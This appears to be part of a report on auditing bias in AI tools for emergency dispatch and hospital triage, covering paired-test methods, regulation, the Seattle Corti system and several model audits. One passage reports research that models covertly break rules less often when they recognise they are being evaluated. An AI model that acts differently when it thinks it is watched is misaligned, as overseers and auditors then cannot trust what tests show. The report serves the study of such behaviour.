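The choice of control can exaggerate an effect. Aljohani and colleagues compared each added phrase with a case that had no added phrase. Adding that the family needed an interpreter changed 26% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, but adding only that their language was English changed 19%. Much of the first figure may therefore be a reaction to any extra line in the note. In a direct comparison of the two phrases, the model rated the case more urgent with the interpreter phrase 17% of the time and with the English phrase only 5%. An audit of police dispatch that compares a Black suspect with a suspect of unstated race has the same problem, and adding a version with a white suspect would help to solve it.

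An audit that discards refusals can miss bias. Suppose a model refuses to rate only the Black version in 30 pairs and only the white version in 5. If the auditor drops these incomplete pairs, the flip rate will exclude what may be the largest difference in the results. Counting a refusal as an outcome gives a McNemar statistic of (30 − 5)²/35, or about 18, which is much stronger evidence than the 60–40 split. Young and Matthews had only 5 unusable answers in more than 374,000 runs, so refusals were hardly an issue for them.

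An audit in one language cannot show how a model handles another. The interpreter phrase tests how the information that a family speaks little English affects a model's output. It doesn't test whether the model would understand a mother describing the same symptoms in Spanish, or whether speech-recognition software would transcribe her correctly.

Averages can hide large effects in opposite directions. In the Aljohani audit, GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in 40.75% of cases after a phrase was added, but its average change was −0.009 of a level because it moved about as many cases up as down. The directional ratio can also mislead. If a model underrates 40 women with chest pain and 40 men with psychiatric symptoms, the overall ratio is 1 despite the bias against both groups. Separate results for each kind of case would show this bias, but they require more pairs and a stricter threshold for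 *p*.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they realised they were being evaluated. That work did not examine bias between groups, so it is only indirect evidence here. But an audit case is easy to recognise as a test if it is tidy, uses a stereotypical name and asks for a single number.

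Some audit prompts come close to revealing what is being tested. Aljohani and colleagues told the models not to base their ratings on race, language, insurance or housing, so their results describe models that had been warned. The effect of a warning is hard to predict. When Young and Matthews told GPT-4.1-Nano not to let demographics influence its judgement, its flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%, while Gemini's stayed at 11.7%. An auditor can make a test harder to spot by using real transcripts, with their interruptions and errors, and by mixing the two versions of each pair into ordinary traffic at different times.

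### Tracing a difference to the data

Someone who audits a finished model sees only the cases and the answers, which cannot show whether the training data caused a difference. Finding the cause requires more access:

| What the auditor can use | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|
| The finished system | Whether the answer changes with the marker |
| Its prompt and settings | Whether the difference depends on the instructions |
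| Copies of the model from before and after each stage of training | When the difference appeared |
| The training text and records | Whether the difference follows a pattern in the data |
| The means to retrain the model | Whether changing the data changes the difference |

Aljohani and colleagues had the third kind of access to one model because they fine-tuned it themselves. Added phrases of all kinds changed 16.0% of the original model's answers and 5.3% of the fine-tuned model's. This is good evidence that fine-tuning made the model less sensitive to such phrases. It does not show which feature of the roughly 117,000 training cases was responsible, or whether almost any triage training would have had the same effect.

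### Paired tests and live outcomes

The steadier model could still be biased in a way that no paired test would detect. It learned from nurses' ratings. If the nurses tended to underrate symptoms that are more common in girls, the model would learn to underrate those symptoms in everyone, and both versions of each pair would get the same low rating. The flip rate would be zero, but more girls than boys would wait too long.

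Detecting this requires evidence about what patients turned out to need. Young and Matthews checked their models' ratings against hospital admissions. Among patients DeepSeek placed at the same level, women's and men's admission rates differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model looked fair by this measure, although it was more than twice as likely to undertriage the female version of a pair as the male version. Admission is an imperfect measure of need because the doctors who decide whom to admit may be biased themselves.

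An audit of live outcomes follows real cases through the whole service, including speech recognition, the model, the dispatcher who can overrule it and the crew that arrives. It can therefore detect unequal treatment that doesn't show up in any single case. DRJ's *Why Emergency Management's AI Adoption Needs Equity Auditing Requirements*, an opinion article by the paramedic Emily James, gives the hypothetical example of a county that uses AI to decide where its ambulances should wait. The average response time falls, but it rises in a poor district. A paired test on individual calls would miss this, because the harm comes from where the ambulances are parked.

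In a live audit, the groups' cases differ in many ways besides group membership, so a gap in outcomes may reflect different needs. The centre also won't learn some outcomes unless it follows up a random sample of the calls marked routine. If 1% of one group's routine calls and 2% of another's are really emergencies, the centre would need to follow up about 2,300 calls from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People would also come to harm while the centre gathered the evidence.

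It makes sense to run paired tests before a system goes live and again whenever the model or prompt changes, and to monitor outcomes from the first day of use. A bad result in a paired test is enough to delay a launch, but monitoring is still needed even if the result is good.

### Who has to audit

The European Union's AI Act explicitly covers these systems, but as of December 2026 its main duties for them do not yet apply. *Annex III* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists high-risk uses, including systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or triage emergency patients. It also lists systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits, and some that police use to estimate a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim.

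*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the duties for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that installs a dispatch model in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

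The *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, has the main duty concerning data. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also state what the data are supposed to measure and account for where the system will operate. They must look for biases that could endanger people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and act on what they find. These rules address several of the faults described earlier, such as using cost as a measure of illness or using one city's records in another city.

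The article does not require a paired test or set a maximum flip rate. Technical standards could fill in these details, but most are unfinished. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to that month's update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of dispatch, triage and benefits systems will also assess their own compliance, without an outside assessor.

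The data duty is awkward for a tool built on a general language model because the company selling the tool may never have seen the pretraining text. The Act requires that company and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. It is unclear whether that information and access would ever include the pretraining text.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess how a high-risk AI system would affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. The European Commission's *Recital 96* counts health care among these services, so private hospitals may have to do this assessment.

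The 2026 regulation also makes live audits easier. It lets providers and users process sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. Users may run these checks but are not required to. Public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination laws can request a system's documentation from the authorities that supervise the AI market, which can demand it from the provider or user.

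In the United States, the rules depend more on the sector. A 2024 rule from the federal health department required hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts, starting no later than 1 May 2025, to identify decision tools that use race, sex or similar factors and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. It did not prescribe a test. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed rules that had barred the police forces and other bodies it funds from practices with unjustified unequal effects, even where nobody intended to discriminate. A difference in outcomes alone is therefore now a weaker basis for federal action against a police dispatch system.

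James writes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency's guidance on AI in disaster response does not require audits for unequal treatment or make agencies report outcomes by group. James wants agencies to audit training data before a system goes live, then publish the system's results by area, income, race and language. Many agencies already report response times, so for that measure they would mainly need to break down their existing figures.

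## Threat assessment in police and emergency calls

In May 2026, Guey and colleagues published an audit of how eleven general language models prioritise police calls. They found no earlier systematic test of this kind. The models gave higher priorities to calls about some groups and lower priorities to calls about others, but in violent emergencies the group made almost no difference. These results do not fit the explanation that the models had simply learned to associate some groups with danger, which should have raised the priority of calls about those groups.

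### The scale and the calls

The Police Priority Dispatch System, which the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch developed for 911 centres, grades calls from OMEGA to ECHO. Guey and colleagues numbered the levels so that they could average the answers. OMEGA (no officer needed) scores 1, ALPHA (routine follow-up) 2, BRAVO (a past crime or possible danger) 3, DELTA (officers needed immediately) 4 and ECHO (specialised personnel needed) 5.

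The real system has a sixth level, CHARLIE, which the study merged with BRAVO because published descriptions of the two are the same. In practice, DELTA accounts for 46% of calls and ECHO for fewer than 0.01%. Averaging treats every step as equal, but the steps have different consequences. Moving from OMEGA to ALPHA can decide whether an officer deals with the matter at all, and moving from BRAVO to DELTA decides whether officers go at once.

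The researchers wrote 15 pairs of transcripts, five each for religion, gender and race. In the religion pairs, one version mentioned a turban, a hijab, a kufi (a brimless cap) or a Muslim name, and the other had no religious marker. In the race pairs, the caller either described the suspect as a Black man or gave no race. In the gender pairs, the caller, victim or suspect was a woman in one version and a man in the other, so neither version was neutral.

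Each model received every transcript 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, with varied opening and closing phrases such as "Hi, can you hear me?". This produced 15 × 2 × 11 × 2 × 30 = 19,800 answers. Refusals and unclear answers made up at most 0.4% of any category, so they could hardly have affected the results.

For each model, call and language, the researchers calculated the shift in score by subtracting the average without the marker from the average with it. For gender, they subtracted the score for the man from the score for the woman. A shift of +0.5 could mean that half the answers rose by one level. The researchers calculated 330 shifts.

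### Violent calls and ambiguous calls

Six of the 15 calls describe violence in progress, such as a stabbing in a park or a man punching a passenger on a station platform. The average shift in these calls, ignoring direction, was 0.015 levels. In the other nine, it was 0.207 levels, equivalent to about one answer in five moving by a level. These nine include reports of a stolen bicycle, a man standing near a monument for half an hour, and bruises that a neighbour noticed the day after hearing screams. All 34 shifts of half a level or more were in these nine calls.

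The odds calculation for ambiguous evidence would predict this. Human dispatchers also find such calls harder. Guey and colleagues cite a study by Simpson and Orosco of 515,155 police calls, in which dispatchers accurately classified 93% of calls about events in progress and 83% of other calls.

The figure of 0.015 offers limited reassurance. The models rated all six violent calls as DELTA, with or without the marker, but Guey and colleagues had written one of them, an office hostage-taking with confirmed casualties, as an example of ECHO. The models may therefore have rated that call too low. The scale also doesn't distinguish between DELTA calls. When a city has more of them than patrol cars, someone still has to rank them, and a marker could affect that ranking without changing any label.

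The contrast between the two groups of calls may also partly reflect how the researchers sorted them. They introduce the groups by the size of the shifts before describing what the calls have in common. The ambiguous group includes a call about a drunk man harassing people outside a bar, although the harassment is happening during the call.

### Religion, gender, race and language

These are the average shifts, again ignoring direction:

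| Marker | Both languages | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.193 | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.117 | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.082 | 0.109 | 0.055 |

The order of the rows does not show which group the models treat worst. The gender row compares women with men, while the other two compare a marker with no marker, and each row depends on only five calls. A few extreme results also have a large effect. In the religion row, three of the 110 shifts, all from Claude or DeepSeek on the call about the monument, make up about a quarter of the total.

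Guey and colleagues suggest two reasons why race had the smallest effect. Developers may have done more to train their models against racial bias than against religious bias, or the phrase "Black man" may appear in a wider range of contexts in pretraining text than "turban" or "hijab" and so be less strongly associated with any one context. The researchers could not test either explanation because they had only the finished models.

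The gender results were the most consistent in direction. When a stranger followed the caller home at night, a woman's call scored 0.267 levels higher than a man's in English and 0.368 higher in Mandarin, and no model scored the man's call higher in either language. A bruised woman scored 0.091 higher than a bruised man in English and 0.202 higher in Mandarin. When a thief broke into a laundry room and took only underwear, a female victim scored 0.167 higher than a male victim in Mandarin, with no significant difference in English. The attacker's sex mattered much less. Models gave exactly the same priority whether a woman or a man was hitting someone in the street, and the attacker's sex made no significant difference in a hostage-taking at a gym.

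Giving a woman who is followed home higher priority than a man could be accurate if women in that position face more danger, but the audit has no outcome data that could settle this. That argument is weaker for the bruised neighbour, because the caller has already heard the screams and seen the injuries, and a man with the same bruises may need help just as soon.

Averaged over all three categories, the shifts were almost the same size in the two languages, 0.133 in English and 0.128 in Mandarin, but the gender effect roughly doubled in Mandarin and the race effect halved. The English shift for a given model and call correlated only moderately with the Mandarin shift (0.56 for religion, 0.45 for race and 0.30 for gender).

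Besides changing the language, the translator moved the calls to Chinese streets and institutions, so the results don't show what would happen to a Mandarin speaker who calls 911 in Los Angeles. The shifts also don't measure whether the same emergency gets the same priority in both languages, because they compare two versions of a call within one language.

DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest average shift, 0.269, and Llama 4 Maverick had the smallest, 0.033. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second largest, 0.221, but more than half of its total came from the monument call. Replacing one call could therefore change the ranking, and a city should not rely on it to choose a supplier, especially since developers have released newer models.

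### An abandoned bag and a walk home

Two of the ambiguous calls gave opposite results. In one, the caller sees a man leave a backpack in a subway station and walk away quickly. Adding the Muslim marker raised the priority by an average of 0.385 levels in English and 0.227 in Mandarin. In English, nine of the eleven models raised it and one lowered it. If each of those ten models had been equally likely to raise or lower the priority, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because models that share much of their training text are not independent.

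Suppose the marker moves the call from BRAVO to DELTA. The caller and the other passengers get officers sooner, which helps them if the bag is dangerous. The man may only have forgotten his bag, but armed officers are now hurrying to find him. They may also stop other men nearby who fit the description, including Sikh men, many of whom wear turbans.

The bag is equally dangerous with or without the marker. If BRAVO is too low a level for an abandoned bag in a subway, the models' mistake is in the version without the marker, and it harms passengers who wait too long for a response because the man who left the bag did not look Muslim. The audit does not establish the correct level for the call, so it cannot show which version the models got wrong.

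In the other call, a man has followed the caller for several blocks at night, and the caller has just got home. When the caller described him as Black, the priority fell by an average of 0.220 levels in English and 0.110 in Mandarin, though the Mandarin drop could be chance. Seven models lowered the priority in English and at most one raised it. A seven-to-one split would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so this result is less certain than the one for the bag. DeepSeek alone lowered the priority by 1.133 levels, nearly half the total for all eleven models.

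A lower level means the caller waits longer, while the man may still be outside, because they gave a detail that would help officers find him. If the man was only walking the same way, he benefits because officers are less likely to arrive in a hurry and treat him as a threat, but if he meant harm, he has longer to do it or to get away. The result does not necessarily favour Black people, since the person he followed may be Black too.

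The results only partly fit the view that models simply amplify stereotypes, under which a marker associated with danger should raise the priority whenever the other evidence is weak. The subway result fits, as does the call about a drunk man outside a bar, which scored 0.116 levels higher in English when the caller described him as Black. The walk home does not fit, and neither does the call about a man standing near a monument with a backpack. A Muslim marker lowered the priority of that call by an average of 0.233 levels in English and 0.261 in Mandarin. Claude lowered it by two full levels in Mandarin, enough to turn a BRAVO call into a telephone report. The average fall in Mandarin came mostly from Claude and DeepSeek, and the other nine models raised the priority by an average of about 0.07 levels.

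A defender of the view could argue, perhaps rightly, that stereotypes depend on the scene, and that a bag left in a subway brings terrorism to mind more readily than a man near a monument does. But a theory that can explain a shift in either direction after the fact has to predict the shift in some new calls before the audit can count as evidence for it.

Another possibility is that post-training has taught some models to discount a caller whose suspicion seems to rest on someone's appearance. That would be sensible when the only complaint is that a woman in a hijab is asking shoppers for directions, but dangerous when the caller reports being followed. The marker also tended to lower the priority of the call about directions. Associations from pretraining could raise the priority while post-training lowers it, with the outcome depending on the call and the model. Guey and colleagues mention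 overcorrection as a possible cause of the race result but could not test it. Someone with copies of a model from before and after post-training could test it by running the same 30 transcripts through both.

The audit is good evidence against the simple view, at least for these models. It does not show whether skewed data made the models sensitive to group markers. Its result is also the opposite of what Pandey found among human staff in Columbus, who used the gun code more often when the person was not white, though that study covered a different kind of call and a different decision.

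### The missing "white man"

Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct answers to compare with, tested only two languages and did not include a neutral version of the gender calls. They don't mention the limit that matters most for the race results, which is that no caller describes the suspect as a white man. Let *B* be the shift when the caller says "a Black man" instead of giving no race, and *W* the shift when the caller says "a white man". Then

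effect of being described as Black rather than white = *B* − *W*

For the walk home in English, *B* is −0.220 and *W* is unknown. If "a white man" also lowered the priority by 0.220, the difference between the races would be zero, and the models would be reacting to the inclusion of a description, perhaps because it makes the call read more like a report of something that is over. If "a white man" raised the priority by 0.10, the difference would be −0.32, larger than the published figure. The rise for the man outside the bar has the same problem. The religion results do too, because no version mentions a baseball cap or a Christian name.

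The 30 runs per version are also less evidence than they seem, because they consist of ten framings repeated three times. Each model was set to give its most likely answer, so the repeats add little. The researchers assumed that this setting removed random variation and did not measure a noise floor. They also never reworded the body of a call. A different account of being followed home, in which the man tries the door or the caller sounds less certain, might give a different result.

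### Advice on whether to call the police

Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, used home surveillance videos to test language models on the decision to call the police, which comes before a dispatcher rates the call. They compared each model's answer about whether a crime had occurred with its advice about whether to call.

Two of the models, Gemini and Claude, recommended calling the police for around 40% of the videos in which no crime took place. Jain and colleagues thought residents were unlikely to call that often, but they left the comparison with people to later work. They call the mismatch between what happened in the videos and what the models recommended *norm inconsistency*, because the models did not apply a stable rule for how to respond to events. The 40% is not a pure error rate, because a model could reasonably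 advise a call without a crime, for instance if someone in the video was hurt.

The recommendations also varied with the racial make-up of the camera's neighbourhood. This is weaker evidence about race than a paired test would give, since real videos from two neighbourhoods differ in many ways. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. Still, if a doorbell camera's software advised more calls on weak grounds in some streets than in others, the calls reaching the 911 centre would already be skewed, and even a dispatch model that rated each call perfectly would not correct that.

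### Accents and transcription errors

The calls in the dispatch audit were clean written text, while real callers speak, often in distress and over a bad line. Engineers usually measure the accuracy of speech-recognition software by the *word error rate*:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*

where *S* is the number of words the software replaced with others, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number the speaker actually said.

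Word error rate counts every word equally. If a caller says "he is not breathing" and the transcript reads "he is now breathing", the rate is 25%, and a language model that reads the transcript would miss the emergency. If the caller says "um, he is not breathing" and the software drops the "um", the rate is 20%, but the meaning is unchanged.

In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) ran recordings of 13 men with non-standard British accents through a leading open-source transcription system. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts, and the most common error was replacing one word with another. Most of the replacements sounded like the original word but had a different meaning. Many of the replaced words were verbs and proper nouns, which in an emergency call would include what the attacker is doing and the name of the street.

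Some of the replacements turned the sentence into nonsense, which at least gives a dispatcher reading it a reason to listen again. A wrong word that makes sense is more dangerous because nothing in the text shows that it is wrong. Harrington and colleagues studied only speakers with non-standard accents, so their figure of 10% doesn't show how much worse these men fared than speakers of standard English.

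*Earnings-22* (2022) tested several commercial speech-recognition systems on recordings of companies' earnings calls and reported differences in accuracy between speakers from different regions. These calls are a convenient source of varied accents, but executives presenting financial results sound very little like people reporting an emergency.

Stress may make the problem worse for some groups. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for emergency triage in the Caribbean, describes how speakers of Caribbean English tend to shift under acute stress towards creole, which speech recognition software handles worst. A system tested on calm speakers from the islands it serves could therefore still fail them in an emergency. *TRIDENT* proposes flagging transcripts that the software is unsure of, so that dispatchers know to listen to the audio. This should catch garbled passages, but it will miss any word that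 the software gets wrong with high confidence.

None of these three studies measured errors by accent in American 911 calls. It is reasonable to infer that some callers get worse transcripts than others and that a language model will then misjudge more of their calls, but how many more is unknown.

### Seattle's medical calls

Seattle has used AI on 911 medical calls since December 2023 without finding out whether it treats callers equally. Software from Corti, a Danish company, monitors every medical call the fire department handles. When the software classes a call as minor, a message on the dispatcher's screen suggests transferring the caller to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance at once. Callers did not know about this until The Seattle Times published *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) in June.

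The system is probably not a language model like those in the dispatch audit. In 2021 Corti described its product as a machine-learning platform that identifies patterns in live calls and alerts staff to critical illness. A 2019 data-sharing agreement describes an application that analyses voices, listens for intonation and trains on recorded calls. Both descriptions fit a classifier built for one task, though Corti may have changed the software since. According to the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment*, Corti uses a large language model in a separate Seattle pilot, which was due to start in August 2026 and helps paramedics check their notes.

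A general model learns mostly from text unrelated to dispatch, whereas Corti trains the Seattle system on calls from Seattle residents, which it is not allowed to use for other customers. Local calls should represent Seattle's accents better than web text does. But if the software learned which calls are minor from dispatchers' past decisions, it would also have learned any bias in them. The published accounts don't explain what determined whether a training call counted as minor.

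Callers who are transferred to the nurse line can wait a long time for an ambulance. The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response, runs the line, and ambulances ordered by its nurses have been exempt from the city's time standards since 2022. That year Pamela Hogan, aged 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a transfer and was later found dead at home. The AI prompts were introduced later and played no part in her case, but they now lead to more transfers under the same arrangement.

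It is uncertain how much the technology increased transfers to the nurse line. In its publicity, Corti credited the technology with a 50% increase, which the department later corrected to 32%, and other changes over the same period may have contributed. The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, had hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line at more similar rates, but said in 2025 that they had not, so a caller's chance of a transfer still depends on who answers. This suggests that not all dispatchers follow the prompts, which supports the department's claim that dispatchers remain in control.

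In 2019, a technology officer in Seattle's city government warned the fire department in a memo that using AI on medical calls could worsen bias based on traits such as race and gender. The officer recommended steps to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public. Those recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The memo also covered accents and disabilities, FireRescue1 reported, and after it became public in November 2026, experts urged the department to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete.

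The concern is plausible given how the prompts work. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told a city council committee in September 2026 that a prompt can depend on the caller's words, pace and tone (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). A stroke, a speech impairment or a second language can change all three. The linguist Emily Bender made a similar argument in June in her newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, adding that speech software works best when people are calm.

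Nobody has published figures showing that Corti's software diverts callers with certain accents, disabilities or ethnic backgrounds more often than others with the same medical need. The software might even reduce unequal treatment, if dispatchers treat callers less equally without it. Research in Denmark found that Corti's AI recognised cardiac arrest in calls faster than dispatchers did, though with more false alarms. This gives some reason to think that it can help patients, but recognising cardiac arrest is a different task from deciding who can wait.

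At the September meeting, Councilmember Bob Kettle pressed the department on the nurse line, pointing out that the city does not track such waits and so cannot know whether Hogan's was unusual. Scoggins replied that dispatchers make every final decision, that the department has a limited number of units to send, and that callers transferred with minor problems are "now out of our system". KIRO 7's *'Humans must be in the loop'* (2026) reported that Scoggins acknowledged the gap in tracking. Setting time standards for the nurse line would require the contractor's agreement because it signed a new five-year contract in 2025. Kettle said after the meeting that he wanted the city to track the waits and consider setting standards.

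Scoggins's point about dispatchers does not settle the question about equity. A dispatcher has to notice that a prompt is bad before rejecting it, so if the software misreads one group's speech more often, that group depends on dispatchers catching more mistakes. The city could check whether they do, but it would need to record the prompt, the dispatcher's decision, the caller's language and what the patient turned out to need, and follow the case after the transfer.

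In May the department had no figures on whether the AI improved outcomes, and in September officials said the University of Washington was evaluating its effectiveness. They did not say whether the evaluation would compare groups of callers. Sayre has said the next step is to turn the system on for more serious calls, where a wrong prompt would do more harm. The research could continue even if the prompts were suspended, because the software could keep recording its advice without showing it to dispatchers, and reviewers could compare that advice with what happened to each patient.

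## Triage in emergency departments

When patients reach an emergency department, a nurse decides who will see a doctor first. Most American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) for this, which has five levels:

- *Level 1*: the patient needs a life-saving intervention immediately.
- *Level 2*: the patient is at high risk, is confused or hard to rouse, or is in severe pain or distress.
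- *Level 3*: the patient is stable but will probably need two or more resources, such as blood tests, a scan or intravenous fluids.
- *Level 4*: the patient is stable and will probably need one resource.
- *Level 5*: the patient is stable and will probably need none.

Levels 1 and 2 depend on danger, while the other three depend mostly on how many tests and treatments the patient will need. Someone with crushing chest pain is normally a 2, even if they are sitting up and talking. If a model rates them a 3, they wait with patients nobody considers in danger. A change from 3 to 4 may mean only that the patient needs a blood test but no scan. At the Boston hospital whose records several of these audits use, nurses rated 33.5% of patients a 2 and 53.6% a 3, so the line between those two levels affects the most people.

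The triage scale has no separate rules for men and women or for different races, so auditors usually count a different triage decision as bias when only the patient's sex or race has changed. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, which audits sex and race together, but they acknowledge that a patient's sex can sometimes justify a different decision.

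### Ratings of men and women

EQUITRIAGE (Young and Matthews, May 2026) collected 374,275 urgency ratings from five models, using four prompts. With a plain prompt, the share of cases in which the male and female versions of a patient received different ratings ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Much of this may be noise, so the direction of the differences is more informative. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version less urgent 2.15 times as often as it did the male version, and Gemini-3-Flash did so 1.34 times as often. GPT-4.1-Nano tilted slightly against women and Mistral-Small-3.2 slightly against men, but chance could explain both results. Nemotron-3-Super also tilted slightly against men, with a ratio of 0.92, but chance is unlikely to explain that result.

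A ratio does not show how many patients a tilt affects. With a flip rate *f* and a ratio *r*, the net share of pairs in which the woman gets the less urgent rating is

net share = *f* × (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1)

The net loss to women is 12.0% × 1.15/3.15 = 4.4% for DeepSeek, or 44 in every 1,000 pairs. It is 17 per 1,000 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1-Nano. The net loss falls on men for Mistral, at 5 per 1,000, and Nemotron, at 18. Nemotron therefore disadvantages men about as much as Gemini disadvantages women, although Nemotron's ratio is much closer to 1.

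The effect was much larger than average in patients with chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 of these pairs and the man as less urgent in 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83. Young and Matthews had also expected a large gap for psychiatric complaints, but the ratios were only 1.45 for DeepSeek and 1.20 for Gemini.

Heart attacks are more common in men, but the difference narrows with age, so a model that followed base rates for chest pain should treat older men and women more alike. Across all complaints, Gemini's ratio rose from 0.91 in patients under 45 to 2.13 in those aged 65 or over. GPT-4.1-Nano's also rose, while DeepSeek's peaked in middle age. The record of human care shows a different age pattern. Young and Matthews cite a study in which women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack died more than twice as often as men of the same age, a gap that closed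 in old age.

Another audit found bias against young women. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) asked three newer models to assess a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room for 96.7% of young men but only 6.7% of young women. The figures were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At age 65, the gap disappeared in all three models.

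The models tended to diagnose the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, raised pressure inside the skull that is not caused by a tumour and mostly affects women of childbearing age. For men, they kept a tumour among the possible diagnoses. The models were right that the condition is more common in young women, but doctors have to rule out a tumour before diagnosing it. The condition can also damage a patient's sight. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, 30 times per group, so the result shows how large such a bias can be in one case but not how common it is.

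### How a calibrated model can fail a paired test

DeepSeek had the strongest tilt against women in EQUITRIAGE, yet its ratings looked fair when Young and Matthews compared them with hospital admissions. Of the patients it rated level 2, the hospital admitted 58% of the women and 57% of the men. At level 3, the hospital admitted 43% of each. The largest gap at any level was 1.3 percentage points, within the 3-point limit the researchers had set in advance.

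The two results are compatible because calibration compares only patients who received the same rating. Suppose a model correctly places 1,000 women at level 2, of whom 58% need admission, and 1,000 at level 3, of whom 43% do, and that the figures for men are the same. If the model then wrongly moves 200 randomly chosen women from level 2 to level 3, the admission rate among the 800 women left at level 2 is still 58%. Level 3 now holds 1,200 women, of whom 430 + 116 = 546 need admission, or 45.5%. That is only 2.5 points above the rate for men at level 3, so the model would pass a calibration test despite downgrading one in five of the level 2 women.

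Men and women are equally ill in the example, so this is not the conflict that Chouldechova proved, which requires different base rates. The test has little power to detect the error because the downgraded women mix with a much larger number of others, and a hospital that checked only calibration by sex would have approved DeepSeek.

### Three changes to the prompt

Young and Matthews also tried three ways of reducing the bias without retraining. One removed the patient's name, age and sex. Another told the model to use only clinical signs and not to let demographics influence it, and the third asked it to reason step by step. They measured the cost as a loss of agreement with the nurses who had treated the patients:

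agreement = 1 − (average squared difference between model and nurse)/(average squared difference expected by chance)

This statistic, the quadratic-weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It squares the size of each error, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. Each cell below gives the flip rate and then the agreement.

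| Model | Plain prompt | Details removed | Fairness instruction | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7%, 0.60 | 0.5%, 0.58 | 11.7%, 0.60 | 11.6%, 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0%, 0.54 | 11.9%, 0.45 | 11.3%, 0.51 | 57.5%, 0.36 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7%, 0.50 | 13.5%, 0.46 | 34.3%, 0.43 | 46.9%, 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9%, 0.46 | 4.8%, 0.42 | 38.1%, 0.42 | 46.9%, 0.27 |
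| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8%, 0.44 | 63.5%, 0.21 | 48.9%, 0.37 | 63.9%, −0.02 |

Removing the details barely changed Gemini's agreement but halved Nemotron's. Some of the loss probably comes from hiding the patient's age, which a nurse would want to know. Gemini's fall to 0.5% is less impressive than it looks, because without the details the two versions of a case are the same text. The model could still infer a real patient's sex from her medication and rate her lower, which this test would not detect.

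Young and Matthews then put the age back and left out only the name and sex. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25, and they concluded that age accounted for part of its bias. That conclusion is doubtful because in this condition they compared each stripped case with its own original, not with a version of the opposite sex, so the 1.25 and the 2.15 measure different things. The two versions in a pair also have the same age, so age alone could not make a model treat them differently.

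The fairness instruction helped only Gemini, whose ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of agreement. DeepSeek's ratio barely changed, from 2.15 to 2.12, and GPT-4.1-Nano's went from near balance to 0.80, a clear bias against men.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced agreement in all five models. Gemini rated 93% of patients level 1, which would make its ratings useless in a hospital. Young and Matthews suggest that when a model has to list risk factors, it treats each one as a reason for more urgency. DeepSeek's ratio fell to 1.35, but its flip rate rose so much that the net number of women with the less urgent rating nearly doubled, from 44 to 86 per 1,000 pairs.

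### A model trained on nurses' decisions

The five models in EQUITRIAGE were general models that had not been trained on the hospital's records, so the audit could not trace their bias to those records. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a known set of decisions. They took 144,888 adult visits to Bordeaux University Hospital between 2016 and 2021 and fine-tuned a language model, Mistral NeMo 12B, on half of them to predict the nurse's rating on a French five-level scale. A second model then rewrote the other 72,444 cases with the patient's sex changed. An emergency doctor and a researcher checked 500 of these rewrites and judged none a failure.

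Changing the patient's sex changed 8.4% of the ratings. Changing a man to a woman made the rating less urgent in 4.9% of cases and more urgent in 3.6%, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Changing a woman to a man raised urgency more often than it lowered it, by 0.8 points. Across both groups, the same patient was an estimated 1.1 points more likely to get a less urgent rating as a woman than as a man (95% interval, 0.9 to 1.3).

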